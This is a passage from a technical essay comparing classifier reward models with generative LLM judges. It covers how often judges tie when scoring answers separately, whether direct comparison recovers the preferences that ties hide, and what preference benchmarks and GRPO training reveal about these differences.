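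The training data can make this worse. Wang and colleagues let annotators mark both responses as too bad to compare but excluded those judgements, so the classifier learned nothing from them about what makes an answer unacceptable. Scores from different classifiers aren't comparable either. Skywork V1 gave "Novak Djokovic", a correct answer to the Wimbledon question, a score of −1.3, while ArmoRM gave it 0.084. For this reason, Malik and colleagues converted every score to a rank when they compared reward models' preferences.

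A written grade at least refers to a stated standard. If the instruction defines 3 as seriously flawed and 9 as accurate and clear, a developer can use those definitions to choose a cutoff, even if the judge's scores run too high. The regression models in *HelpSteer2-Preference* have a similar reference scale, because they predict a helpfulness rating from 0 to 4.

A developer can add a threshold to a classifier by scoring answers that people have already accepted or rejected and finding the cut-off that best separates them. The threshold will work on new prompts only if the hidden constant stays about the same across prompts. Training on comparisons between answers to different prompts, as Sun and colleagues propose, would help because the loss would then also depend on the differences between prompts.

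## Whether the grader misses the difference or does not report it

When a judge gives basil answers A and B a 9 each, it may have no usable preference between them, or it may have one that the written score leaves out. The developer needs a better judge if the preference is missing, but only a different way of asking if it is unreported. "Preference" here means that the judge favours the better answer more often than chance when the question is asked in another form, which a developer can observe.

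### What each explanation predicts

To find out whether a judge misses a difference or does not report it, a developer can take pairs of answers that the judge tied but trusted reference labels rank differently, and ask the judge to compare the two answers directly. If the judge has no preference, it will declare a tie or pick a winner that often changes when the answers swap places, and its picks will be right about half the time. If it has a preference that it did not report, it will pick the better answer well over half the time and usually make the same choice in both orders. Fewer ties alone are weak evidence of an unreported preference, because a prompt that discourages ties will produce winners in either case.

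Accuracy on the tied pairs gives a rough estimate of how many preferences went unreported. If the judge has the right preference on a share u of these pairs and guesses on the rest, then

accuracy = u + (1 − u) / 2, so u = 2 × accuracy − 1

An accuracy of 75% would mean a usable preference on half the pairs. Real preferences vary in strength, so u is only a summary.

A judge may need to see both answers to notice that A mentions drainage and B doesn't. If so, direct comparison created the preference, and the judge had none to report when it scored the answers separately. A cleaner test keeps the readings separate and gets more information from each one, by averaging repeated scores or taking the expected score. Wang, Zhang and Choi ran a test of this kind on RewardBench. On pairs that tied on GPT-4o's most probable score, the better answer had the higher expected score 72% of the time, so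 u was about 44%. Many of those ties were unreported preferences, although most of the pairs had a clear winner.

### Asking GPT-5 to compare answers it had tied

Landesberg tested direct comparison on the dataset in which GPT-5's separate scores tied 67% of pairs and had a within-prompt correlation of only 0.27 with the reference labels. The dataset has 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four answers each. For each prompt, two answers came from the same Llama 3.3 70B set-up, one from that model with a different system prompt, and one from a Llama model with 405 billion parameters.

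The reference labels tied only 16% of pairs. Choosing the highest-scoring answer gave a recovery of 21.0% and found the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for a random choice among four. The grader gave different scores to a third of pairs, but only about 1% of prompts had a single highest-scoring answer. So the scores mostly separated weaker answers from a group tied for the top score.

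Landesberg then asked GPT-5 which answer was better in each of 7,000 pairs. The prompt allowed a tie only if the answers were "truly indistinguishable".

| Measure | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Accuracy when the judge picked a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Accuracy with ties counted as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Each recovery figure is almost exactly twice the accuracy in the row above, minus one. This suggests that every pair counted equally, however large the difference in quality, and so that the 21.1% is not the same measure as the 21.0% for best-of-four. The results are also somewhat higher because 500 of the 7,000 pairs are easy ones, with a normal answer and a deliberately unhelpful one.

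The most useful evidence comes from the 3,662 pairs whose answers got equal scores when graded separately but were not tied in the reference labels. When GPT-5 compared the answers directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time, so u was 57%. If the same judge produced the scores and the comparisons, then in more than half of these ties it had a preference that its scores did not show but a direct comparison could.

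But GPT-5 also picked winners in pairs that the reference labels marked as ties. The published rates imply that about 520 pairs were tied in both the scores and the labels, and that GPT-5 still named a winner in at least three-fifths of them. Some of those verdicts may reflect real differences that the labels don't capture, but others probably reflect the oversensitivity that classifiers show on equally good answers.

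### Five other judges

Landesberg repeated the scoring test with five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within prompts | Pairs tied | Accuracy when scores differ | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 77.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 74.8% | 43.6% |
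| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 66.4% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 60.4% | 18.6% |

Every judge did better overall than within prompts, but the tie rate explains only part of the variation in recovery. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama tied about the same share of pairs, yet Claude's recovery was more than twice as high because it was right far more often when its scores differed. Llama's low accuracy on those pairs suggests that it often has no usable preference for a new question format to bring out. GPT-5.2 was about as accurate as Claude when its scores differed, but it gave different scores to nearly twice as many pairs. It also wrote its scores one answer at a time, so that format does not always lead to a tie rate near 60%.

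### Where the reference labels come from

Landesberg says only that the reference labels are scores from an earlier evaluation pipeline, released with the answers. That pipeline is very probably the one in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which used 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and a matching set of five answer sources. Its labels came from the same dated version of GPT-5 that Landesberg names as the judge.

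The accuracy figures therefore probably measure how consistent GPT-5's judgments are with each other, not how well they match people's judgments. This is a smaller problem here than it would be in a test of quality, because if GPT-5 ties two answers in one format and then picks the one it scored higher elsewhere, it does have a consistent preference. But any bias that affects both the labels and the comparisons, such as favoring longer answers, would raise the measured accuracy.

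The low recovery from separate scores is harder to explain. If GPT-5 produced both the scores and the labels, a correlation of 0.27 within prompts is surprisingly weak. In a later test on 40 prompts, GPT-5's separate scores had a recovery of 79.8%, compared with 21.0% in the main result. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, since using only 40 prompts would widen the main result's 95% interval from about 2 points either way to about 25. The main results look much more like Gemini 2.5 Flash's than GPT-5.2's.

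Landesberg and Narayan paired their GPT-5 labels with a judge that cost one-sixteenth as much. The main analysis may have used stored scores from that cheaper judge, or the prompts or labels may have differed between the tests. The published details don't settle the question. If the main analysis used a weaker model's scores, the rise in recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% reflects both a better format and a better judge, and the 57% estimate doesn't measure what one judge left unreported.

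The labels support the same conclusion. They are also scores for single answers, and only 16% of pairs tie, so GPT-5 can apparently tell most of these answers apart without seeing them side by side.

Landesberg also tested written scores on 512 mathematics prompts, where the labels record whether each solution is correct. Recovery was about 30%, so weak selection doesn't depend on labels from GPT-5. But Landesberg didn't ask the grader for comparisons in that test, so the results can't show whether it lacked a preference or had one it didn't report.

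### Where comparison stops helping

Accuracy in the comparisons fell as the answers got closer in quality, from 94.1% on pairs with the largest gaps in the reference labels to 66.3% on pairs with the smallest. By the formula above, GPT-5 had a usable preference on about 88% of the pairs with the largest gaps and 33% of those with the smallest. In most ties on the closest pairs, the grader therefore seems to have had no usable preference to report. These are also the pairs for which developers most want a finer grader.

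A smaller test of 490 pairs fits this pattern. Landesberg asked the judge for the probability that answer A was better than answer B. When its estimates were above 80%, averaging 88%, A was better in 76% of pairs. When they were below 20%, A was better in 12%. Between those extremes, the estimates carried almost no information:

| Average stated probability for A | How often A was better |
|---|---|
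| 29% | 41% |
| 43% | 53% |
| 69% | 46% |

The groups may be small, so the exact figures are unreliable. Still, we would expect figures like these from a judge with real preferences on clear pairs and very weak ones on the rest.

Choosing among four answers is also a harder test than choosing between two. Landesberg tested whether judges selected better answers by making all six comparisons among four answers than by scoring each answer separately. For GPT-4.1-mini, on 100 prompts, recovery was 26.2% with scores and 12.3% with comparisons. For GPT-5, on 40 prompts, it was 79.8% with scores and 68.6% with comparisons. The comparisons used at least twice as many tokens as the scores. Differences of 11 to 14 points could be chance in samples this small, but the results show no sign of the large gain that comparison brought on single pairs.

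One likely reason is that the best answer now has to win three comparisons. If each verdict is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, the best answer wins all three only 51% of the time. GPT-5's separate scores were also so good on these prompts that comparing answers could improve little on them.

A larger analysis of 3,741 prompts seems to contradict this, since comparisons raised best-of-four recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%. But the analysis reused existing comparisons, and almost no prompt had all six comparisons. Landesberg treats the result as exploratory, and it also depends on the same puzzling separate scores as the main benchmark.

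In the same analysis, Landesberg tested whether coarse scores were the cause. Grouping the scores into 20 levels left the tie rate at about 65% and recovery at 20.7%, which Landesberg takes as a sign that coarseness is not the only cause. This is a weak test because the raw scores already had only about 20 values, so the grouping hardly changed them. A useful test would make the scores finer.

A simulation in the same study held the judge's noise fixed and varied the number of score levels. Recovery fell only from 57.6% with a continuous score to 54.9% with 20 levels, but it fell to 40.8% with five. So the limit of 20 levels matters much less than the bunching of scores within each prompt.

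Averaging repeated scores makes them finer, and the judge still reads each answer separately. On 500 prompts, Landesberg had the judge score each answer five times and took the mean. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the new winners were little better than random choices among the tied answers. If the same judge made the comparisons, this suggests that much of its success in them came from seeing both answers at once. Five samples may also be too few to reveal a slight preference.

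### Training separate scores on relative preferences

A developer can also train a model so that the scores it writes for single answers reflect more of its preferences. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) do this in *IRPM*, using only pairs of answers with the better one marked. The model reads the preferred answer alone and writes four critiques, each ending in a score from 0.0 to 10.0. It then does the same for the rejected answer.

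Each score for the preferred answer gets a reward of +1 if it is above the rejected answer's average score, and −1 if it isn't. Each score for the rejected answer gets +1 if it is below the preferred answer's average. Suppose the scores are as follows.

| Answer | Four scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 8.5, 8.0, 8.0, 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Rejected | 8.0, 7.5, 7.5, 7.0 | 7.5 |

The preferred answer's 7.5 and the rejected answer's 8.0 each get a reward of −1, and the other six scores get +1. GRPO then makes the critiques and scores that got +1 more likely. If annotators called the preferred answer "much better", its scores must exceed the rejected answer's by more than one point.

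The model scores each answer separately, but it learns to score it relative to other answers to the same prompt. Song and colleagues also tried using the Bradley-Terry probability as the reward. That reward keeps growing as the gap between the scores widens, even after the answers are in the right order, and the scores moved towards the extremes until training collapsed.

The trained model, based on Qwen3-32B, still gave both answers in some pairs the same score when it wrote one score per answer. Averaging several scores for each answer removed nearly all of these ties.

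| Scores averaged per answer | Pairs tied | Average accuracy on four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2% | 77.2% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 79.6% |
| 8 | 0.47% | 81.4% |

The fall in ties is weak evidence by itself, because noise also breaks ties. The rise in accuracy is better evidence. Song and colleagues count a tie as half right, so breaking ties at random would not raise accuracy on average.

Better tie-breaking can't explain the whole gain either. Averaging eight scores broke ties in about 7.7% of all pairs. Ranking all of these pairs correctly would add 3.9 points, but accuracy rose by 4.2, so the averages must also have corrected some pairs that single scores had put in the wrong order. If the model got 70% of the formerly tied pairs right, they would account for only about 1.5 points, and most of the gain would come from reducing noise in the other scores.

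So this model's separate readings contain preferences that a single written score reflects poorly. The result is weaker evidence about answers as close as A and B, because Song and colleagues removed pairs with slight preferences from the training data, and most benchmark pairs have a definite winner. The tie rates cover only the trained model, so they don't show how much the training reduced ties.

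A generative model that scores answers one at a time can be nearly as accurate as one that compares them directly, if it is trained on relative preferences. The *IRPM* model, which was trained this way, averaged 77.1% on two benchmarks. With the same base model and data, a generative model that compared answers in pairs averaged 77.7%. A Bradley-Terry classifier averaged 71.6%.

### Ties that comparison rarely broke

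Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ConRub-Med*, found far fewer usable preferences among answers with tied scores. They trained a small language model to answer medical questions, sampling eight answers to each. A judge model, Qwen3-32B, checked each answer against a list of about 11 criteria. It gave +1 for each point the answer covered correctly, 0 for each it missed and −1 for each it got wrong. The reward was the average of these marks, with a penalty for excessive length.

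When all eight answers received the same reward, GRPO had nothing to learn from. The program then split the answers at random into four pairs and asked the same judge which answer in each pair was better, once in each order. It accepted a preference only if the same answer won both times.

This happened in 847 groups, which contain 3,388 pairs. The program accepted 120 preferences (3.5% of the pairs), all from 90 of the groups. The other 757 groups still gave the policy no signal.

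That rate is far below chance, since a judge that guessed at random would pick the same answer in both orders half the time. The Qwen judge must therefore have declared many ties or often favoured the same position in both orders. A strong position bias could hide slight preferences that averaging the judge's token probabilities over the two orders might recover. So the low rate shows only that the judge had few preferences strong enough to hold when the answers were swapped.

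The test also differs from Landesberg's in nearly every respect.

| | Landesberg | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the answers | Two Llama models, one with two different prompts | Eight samples from one small model in training |
| What tied | Two overall scores | Eight averages over a list of criteria |
| Pairs that count | Only those that the reference labels separate | All pairs in the tied groups |
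| Rule for accepting a preference | Any verdict for one answer | The same winner in both orders |
| Judge in the comparison | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B |

The choice of pairs matters most, because the 78.5% is accuracy on answers labelled as different, while the 3.5% is a yield from answers that may not differ. Every answer had the maximum reward in 65% of the tied groups in the first pass through the data and in 85% in the third. In those groups, the judge had found that all eight answers covered every criterion without an error, and many of them may have been equally good.

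The prompts also gave opposing instructions about ties. Landesberg told the judge to avoid them. Zhu and colleagues gave their judge the criteria on which the answers had already tied, and told it not to break a tie over uncertain claims outside those criteria. It could still break a tie over a clear medical error that the criteria missed, and in one published case it found a calculation mistake in one of two answers with identical marks.

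Ties like those in *ConRub-Med* are more likely late in training, because the policy's samples resemble one another. In one small test of similar answers by Landesberg, GPT-4.1-mini scored four samples from the same Llama model on each of 24 prompts. It tied 69% of pairs, and its recovery was only 2.2%. It scored each answer separately, so the test doesn't show whether comparing the answers would have helped.

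Zhu and colleagues had no reference labels for the tied answers, so the accuracy of the 120 preferences is unknown. The longer answer won half of them, which is some evidence against a simple length bias. When the preferences were used in training, the average on three general benchmarks rose from 63.0 to 74.3, but most of the gain came from one instruction-following test, where the score rose from 44.4 to 74.7. The gain may well be variation between runs, because the preferences affected fewer than 1% of the groups in training and each version was trained only once.

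## What preference benchmarks show

A preference benchmark is a set of prompts, each with answers whose order of quality its makers already know. A reward model's result is usually the share of prompts on which it scores the best answer highest. A benchmark would need four things to show whether classifiers separate good answers better than generative graders do: several good answers to each prompt, a reliable order among them, results for both designs and a count of ties. None of the benchmarks below has all four.

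### One good answer against flawed ones

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin et al., 2024) introduced RewardBench, which became the most widely used test of reward models. Its four main sections contain 2,985 pairs of answers. Nearly half compare correct code or mathematics with a version that contains errors, and another quarter test safety. Many of the ordinary chat pairs compare an answer from a strong model with one from a much weaker model, or an answer rated 10 with an answer rated 1. The most closely matched pairs are a group of 37 in which one answer was rated 7 or 8 and the other 5 or 6.

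In the Chat-Hard section, 319 of the 456 pairs are adversarial, although *HelpSteer2-Preference* describes the section as comparing good responses with great ones. A typical adversarial pair sets a correct answer against a polished answer to a slightly different question. A high score on Chat-Hard therefore mostly shows that a grader can tell when an answer doesn't address the question. It is a weak guide to how the grader would order basil answers A and B.

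Later benchmarks are harder, but most have the same basic design. RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, has one correct answer and three incorrect ones for each prompt outside its Ties subset. RM-Bench and JudgeBench use pairs with one correct answer. The main exception is WritingPreferenceBench, a creative writing benchmark from *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) designed to exclude obvious errors from both answers.

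| Benchmark | Answers per prompt | What makes an answer worse |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2 | Errors, harmful content, an answer to the wrong question, or a weaker model |
| RewardBench 2, outside Ties | 4 | Factual or mathematical errors, a missed instruction, unsafe content, or drifting off topic |
| RM-Bench | 2 | An error, which in the chat pairs can be a single word |
| JudgeBench | 2 | A wrong answer to a question of knowledge, logic, mathematics or coding |
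| WritingPreferenceBench | 2 | Less original or less stylish writing |

The first four benchmarks mostly test whether a grader would prefer A to D in the basil example, although the flaw can be much harder to spot than the dark cupboard in D. Only WritingPreferenceBench regularly compares two acceptable answers.

### Both designs trained on the same data

The fairest comparisons train a classifier and a generative model on the same preference pairs. In *GRAM*, Wang and colleagues trained both from the same Llama model on 400,000 samples from the public Unified-Feedback collection. They tested them on 1,000 new samples from that collection and on two unrelated benchmarks, RewardBench and HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

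| Model | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 8 billion parameters | 69.3% | 74.1% | 76.0% |
| Generative, 8 billion parameters | 66.8% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
| Classifier, 3 billion parameters | 68.3% | 72.8% | 76.1% |
| Generative, 3 billion parameters | 65.3% | 78.8% | 77.2% |

The classifiers did better on data like their training data, and the generative models did better on other data. The classifiers' lead of 2.5 to 3 points could be due to chance, since each figure on the 1,000 samples has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The generative models' lead of about 6 points on RewardBench is too large to be due to chance.

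Wang and colleagues suggest that a capable language model overfits to the Bradley-Terry loss because its signal is so direct. They think the generative model is forced to learn something more general because it has the messier task of processing an instruction and two responses in one sequence. This is plausible, but their attempts to reduce the classifiers' overfitting had mixed results. Adding a text-generation loss to the classifiers' training raised the larger one's RewardBench score from 74.1% to 77.4% but lowered the smaller one's from 72.8% to 71.2%.

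The full GRAM recipe adds label smoothing and a first stage of training on unlabelled responses. With it, the larger generative model scored 85.1% on RewardBench and 70.4% on Unified-Feedback. It beat the plain classifier even on the familiar data of Unified-Feedback, though the classifier with the extra loss scored higher there, at 72.7%. Changes to the training recipe affected these results about as much as the choice between a generative model and a classifier did.

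None of this tests written scores, because the generative models gave verdict-token probabilities and would almost never tie.

Wang and colleagues also tried best-of-N, with up to 244 answers per prompt from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This is closer to the choice between A, B and C, because one model wrote all the candidates. The classifiers' picks scored well with a reward model trained on Unified-Feedback, but less well with one trained on preferences from AlpacaFarm, a separate dataset that better matched the test prompts. This agrees with the pairwise results. But both measures of quality were reward models, so it's hard to know whether people would have noticed the difference.

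Other comparisons that used the same base model and data for both kinds of reward model had mixed results. The classifier did slightly better in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, while the generative model did much better in *IRPM*, even though it wrote a score for each answer separately. Evidently, a generative model can do better than a classifier on benchmarks like these even when its written scores are coarse.

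### HelpSteer3-Preference

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected human judgements on more than 40,000 pairs of responses and trained both classifier and generative reward models on them. They trained the classifiers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They tried the same base model for the generative models without success, so they switched to a related 49-billion-parameter model that already reasoned before answering. The comparison therefore uses the same data but different base models.

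They repeated the training with different parts of the dataset and with the older HelpSteer2-Preference data. The generative results below use one written critique per response.

| Training data | RM-Bench, classifier | RM-Bench, generative | JudgeBench, classifier | JudgeBench, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of HelpSteer3-Preference | 78.5% | 82.7% | 68.9% | 75.1% |
| English parts | 79.9% | 82.8% | 73.7% | 73.4% |
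| Multilingual part | 82.4% | 84.2% | 69.4% | 72.3% |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 72.0% |

The generative model scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. Some of its smaller leads on JudgeBench may be due to chance, since the published percentages are consistent with a test of only 350 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 2.4 points. Averaging the scores from 32 critiques raised the best generative results to 85.5% on RM-Bench and 78.6% on JudgeBench, perhaps partly by breaking ties.

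The generative models' overall lead on RM-Bench comes from mathematics and coding. Across the four sets of training data, they led by 8 to 17 points in mathematics and by 5 to 10 in coding. Safety results differed by less than two points. In chat, the two designs were level on one set and the classifier led on the other three, with a lead of 9.0 points when both were trained on the multilingual part.

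That chat result is more relevant to near-equal answers than the overall average is. RM-Bench builds its chat pairs by inserting a small error into a good GPT-4o response, so the two texts can be almost identical. The classifiers were at least as good as the generative models at catching these errors. But one answer in each pair is still wrong, so the result shows sensitivity to small defects and may not apply to preferences between two sound answers.

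RM-Bench also varies length and formatting. In its hard pairs, the worse answer is longer or has more headings, bold text and lists. On these pairs, the classifier trained on the multilingual part scored 80.0%, the generative model trained on the same data scored 75.1%, and the classifier trained on the English parts scored 71.1%. The English-trained classifier preferred a short correct answer to a short incorrect one 84.6% of the time, but to a long incorrect one only 59.8% of the time. Training data made a bigger difference in this comparison than model design, and a classifier trained on the wrong data can give two answers widely different scores mostly because their lengths differ.

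### What the leaderboards add

The original RewardBench results favoured classifiers. In 2024, the best open model was the classifier ArmoRM, which scored 89.0%, while the best open chat model prompted as a judge, Llama 3 70B, scored 75.4%. Closed models came closer to ArmoRM. GPT-4 averaged 86.0% on the four main sections, compared with ArmoRM's 90.8%.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Wang and colleagues explain in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that top models have passed 95% on RewardBench and that some of its pairs contain clues to the preferred answer. In the mathematics pairs, for example, correct and incorrect answers present their final result in different formats, so a model could learn to prefer the format. GPT-4 also chose the winners for some Chat-Hard pairs, which favors reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

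RewardBench 2 is newer and harder. The table below averages the published results of its 21 leading models over each subject except Ties. As before, the second group is mostly classifiers.

| Subject | Average of 6 LLM judges | Average of 15 other reward models | Best LLM judge | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 78.5% | 75.9% | 87.2% | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | 53.2% | 44.5% | 61.9% | 66.3% |
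| Mathematics | 78.2% | 69.1% | 89.8% | 77.6% |
| Safety | 90.1% | 93.3% | 91.3% | 96.9% |
| Staying on topic | 89.5% | 94.0% | 97.0% | 98.4% |

The judges clearly lead in mathematics, and the classifiers lead on safety and staying on topic. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier with 8 billion parameters, has the highest average over all five subjects, at 84.7%. The best judge, which has 72 billion parameters, averages 80.5%. These models come from the top of a leaderboard, so their averages are weak evidence about a typical model of either kind. Commercial safety filters may also have blocked some of the judges' answers in the safety test.

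Malik and colleagues show that these results are useful for best-of-N. Across 113 reward models, the average RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with how well the model picked from 16 candidates on other tasks. But they deliberately used a fairly weak model to generate the candidates, because with stronger models too many of the 16 answers were correct for the results to give a useful signal. The correlation therefore shows that a high benchmark score goes with avoiding bad answers, but not whether it goes with choosing well among mostly good ones, which is the case that matters here.

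Newer classifiers have also improved a lot on the other two benchmarks. Before *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the best published reward model scored 70.1% on RM-Bench and 64.3% on JudgeBench. The new classifiers raised these scores to 82.4% and 73.7%. These figures are from 2025, and other models may have passed them since.

The prompted judges in RewardBench 2 are also from 2025 or earlier, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. More recent work sometimes uses even older ones. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (September 2026) give GPT-4o as their example of a strong generative judge. In Landesberg's results, GPT-5.2 tied less than half as many pairs as Claude Sonnet 4, which suggests that judges can change quickly. The averages above could easily be too low for a frontier model from 2026, so a developer who plans to use one should test it directly.

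### Checkable answers and matters of taste

Generative judges do best on mathematics in nearly every benchmark, including the reasoning part of Long-form RewardBench, probably because a judge that writes before it grades can work out the answer and compare the responses with it. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *S2J*, using problems with known solutions. When they put the correct answer in the prompt, all the judges reached about 95% accuracy. Without it, the judges picked the wrong response on 15% to 35% of the problems they could solve themselves.

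Sun and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter judge to solve each problem before comparing the two responses. They tested it on PPE, a benchmark with one part based on checkable tasks and another based on people's votes in Chatbot Arena. Accuracy rose from 56.7% to 65.5% on the checkable part and from 60.4% to 64.3% on the votes. The gain was larger on the part with problems to solve, but the training also included ordinary preference data, so the improvement can't all be attributed to solving first.

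Neither design predicts votes well. The 7-billion-parameter generative models that Sun and colleagues tested scored between 53.5% and 65.2% on that part of the benchmark. Three older classifiers in *Diffusion Reward Models*, with 7 to 34 billion parameters, scored between 59.6% and 62.8%. The two studies did not use exactly the same test samples, so small differences between their results are not meaningful. Scores are probably low partly because voters disagree on close pairs.

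WritingPreferenceBench uses expert ratings instead of single votes. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of responses, covering fiction, poetry, advertising, speeches and other kinds of writing. Ying and colleagues had 20 language models write five responses to each prompt, then removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual problems or ignoring the prompt. Trained annotators rated the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. A pair qualified only if the ratings differed by at least one point, at least two of three annotators agreed on which response was better, and the lengths were not too different.

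In the English pairs, the median rating was 3 for the better response and 2 for the worse one, so a typical pair consists of two good answers. In the Chinese pairs, the medians were 3 and 1. These pairs nevertheless differ more in quality than A and B, because a full point is a large gap on a four-point scale and pairs that annotators disagreed on were excluded.

The table gives averages of the published results, with the range of individual models in brackets.

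| Type of grader | Models | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | 4 | 52.3% (46.8–62.6) | 53.1% (51.2–55.6) |
| Prompted LLM judges | 14 | 55.5% (46.4–68.7) | 52.0% (42.0–62.7) |
| Generative models trained to reason before judging | 3 | 67.0% (56.8–81.8) | 62.1% (50.3–73.3) |

Ying and colleagues summarise the comparison as 52.7% for classifiers and 81.8% for generative reward models that reason. The 81.8% figure is misleading because it is one model's English score. The three reasoning models average about 65% over both languages. The best classifier in English, RM-Mistral-7B, did about as well as one of them and better than another.

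The three reasoning models all belong to the RM-R1 series. Two of them have 7 billion parameters but were trained from different starting models, and they scored 81.8% and 56.8% in English. Because the two share a design and a size, the 25-point gap is strong evidence that something other than the design produced the top score. Reasoning didn't reliably help the prompted judges either. Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7% in English without extended reasoning, while OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 48.1%.

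Better classifiers were available. One of those tested, AceMath-7B, is a reward model for mathematics, which makes it an odd choice for judging poetry. Its English results also match those of Skywork-Gemma-2-27B exactly in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Some genres also have very few test items. The Chinese poetry scores of 18.2% and 81.8%, which Ying and colleagues present as signs of instability, fit two and nine correct answers out of 11.

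Even so, the benchmark is the best test here of the claim that classifiers separate good answers where generative models don't, and it does not support that claim. Classifiers presumably gave different scores to the two answers in nearly every pair, but on average they scored the better answer higher barely more often than chance.

### Differences that have nothing to do with design

Malik and colleagues trained many classifiers of the same design, and their scores varied widely with the base model and the training data. With the same training data, a classifier based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 61.7% in mathematics and one based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6%. That difference is slightly larger than the average lead of LLM judges over other reward models in mathematics. Changing the data can matter even more. Classifiers based on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 71.3% on staying on topic when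 trained on one preference dataset and 93.7% when trained on another.

RM-R1 shows the same thing for generative models. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the version built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 62.0% on the checkable part of PPE and 65.2% on the votes. The version built on a DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size scored 64.7% and 53.5%. Someone who tested only the second version might conclude that generative models are bad at judging matters of taste.

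Labels made by language models are harder to correct for. For the factuality questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to label which answers were accurate, and dropped about 30% of the items because the two models' labels differed. Keeping only items on which two LLM judges agree may give other LLM judges an advantage.

GPT-4o helped to decide the correct answers, which could raise some classifiers' scores too. Malik and colleagues trained classifiers on two datasets, one of which contains about 270,000 preferences from GPT-4o. Classifiers trained on that dataset scored 8 to 13 points higher on factuality than those trained on the other. They may have learned to recognise facts, or only GPT-4o's opinion of what counts as accurate. The dataset is also more than three times as large as the other, so size could be the reason. In any case, a classifier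 trained on an LLM judge's preferences isn't an independent alternative to that judge.

Another difference is that most of the generative models in these comparisons judged the candidates side by side, while the classifiers scored them one at a time. Side-by-side judging was associated with much higher accuracy on Long-form RewardBench.

### When the rule for ties picks the winner

A benchmark can count a tie as wrong, count it as half right or leave it out. The choice makes almost no difference to classifiers, which hardly ever tie, but it can change the accuracy of a generative model's written scores by more than 20 points. On the ten-point scale, Girrbach and colleagues' 12 judges scored the preferred response higher in 43% of pairs, tied 36% and scored the rejected response higher in 21%. Their accuracy is therefore 43% if ties count as wrong, 61% if ties count as half right and 67% if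 ties are left out. A hypothetical classifier that ordered 58% of the same pairs correctly and never tied would do better than the judges under the first rule and worse under the other two.

| How a tie counts | Judges' accuracy | Classifier's accuracy | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 43% | 58% | Classifier |
| Half right | 43% + 36%/2 = 61% | 58% | Judges |
| Left out | 43% / (43% + 21%) = 67% | 58% | Judges |

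If the classifier were right on 64% of pairs, it would also score higher than the generative model when ties count as half right, and would score lower only when ties are left out. The graders are the same in every row.

Preference benchmarks commonly count ties as wrong. Lambert and colleagues record a win on RewardBench only if the better answer scores higher, and Ying and colleagues use the same formula for reward models. Landesberg's accuracy figure for pairs with different scores excludes ties, so it is informative only alongside the tie rate.

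RewardBench 2 gives partial credit for ties when judges rate each answer from 1 to 10. If the correct answer ties for the top score, the judge earns half a point for a two-way tie, a third for a three-way tie and a quarter for a four-way tie, which is what random tie-breaking would give on average. Malik and colleagues say they needed this rule because judges often gave several of the four candidates the same rating. They publish only the better of each judge's rating and selection results, so a judge that constantly ties when rating can still rank high on the leaderboard if it selects well. A developer who then uses that judge to assign scores may get much worse results than the leaderboard suggests.

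## What the difference does to training, and designs that combine the two

In best-of-N, a tie among A, B and C lowers the quality of the chosen answer by at most the small difference between them, and only for that prompt. In training, the scores affect everything the policy writes afterwards. How much a tie matters depends on the training algorithm and on which other answers the policy sampled.

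### What GRPO does with a tie

GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt, scores them and converts each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

A positive advantage makes the policy more likely to write that answer again, and a negative one less likely. Suppose the group is the four basil answers. One grader writes 9, 9, 9 and 4, and a perfectly trained classifier outputs the true utilities.

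| Answer | Written score | Advantage | Classifier score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.58 | 2.0 | 0.71 |
| B | 9 | 0.58 | 1.8 | 0.55 |
| C | 9 | 0.58 | 1.7 | 0.47 |
| D | 4 | −1.73 | −1.0 | −1.73 |

Both graders discourage D equally. The written scores give A no advantage over B, but even the perfect classifier gives it only a slight one. While the policy still produces many bad answers, ties among the good ones do little harm to training.

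The picture changes when the policy samples only A, B and C.

| Answer | Written score | Advantage | Classifier score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
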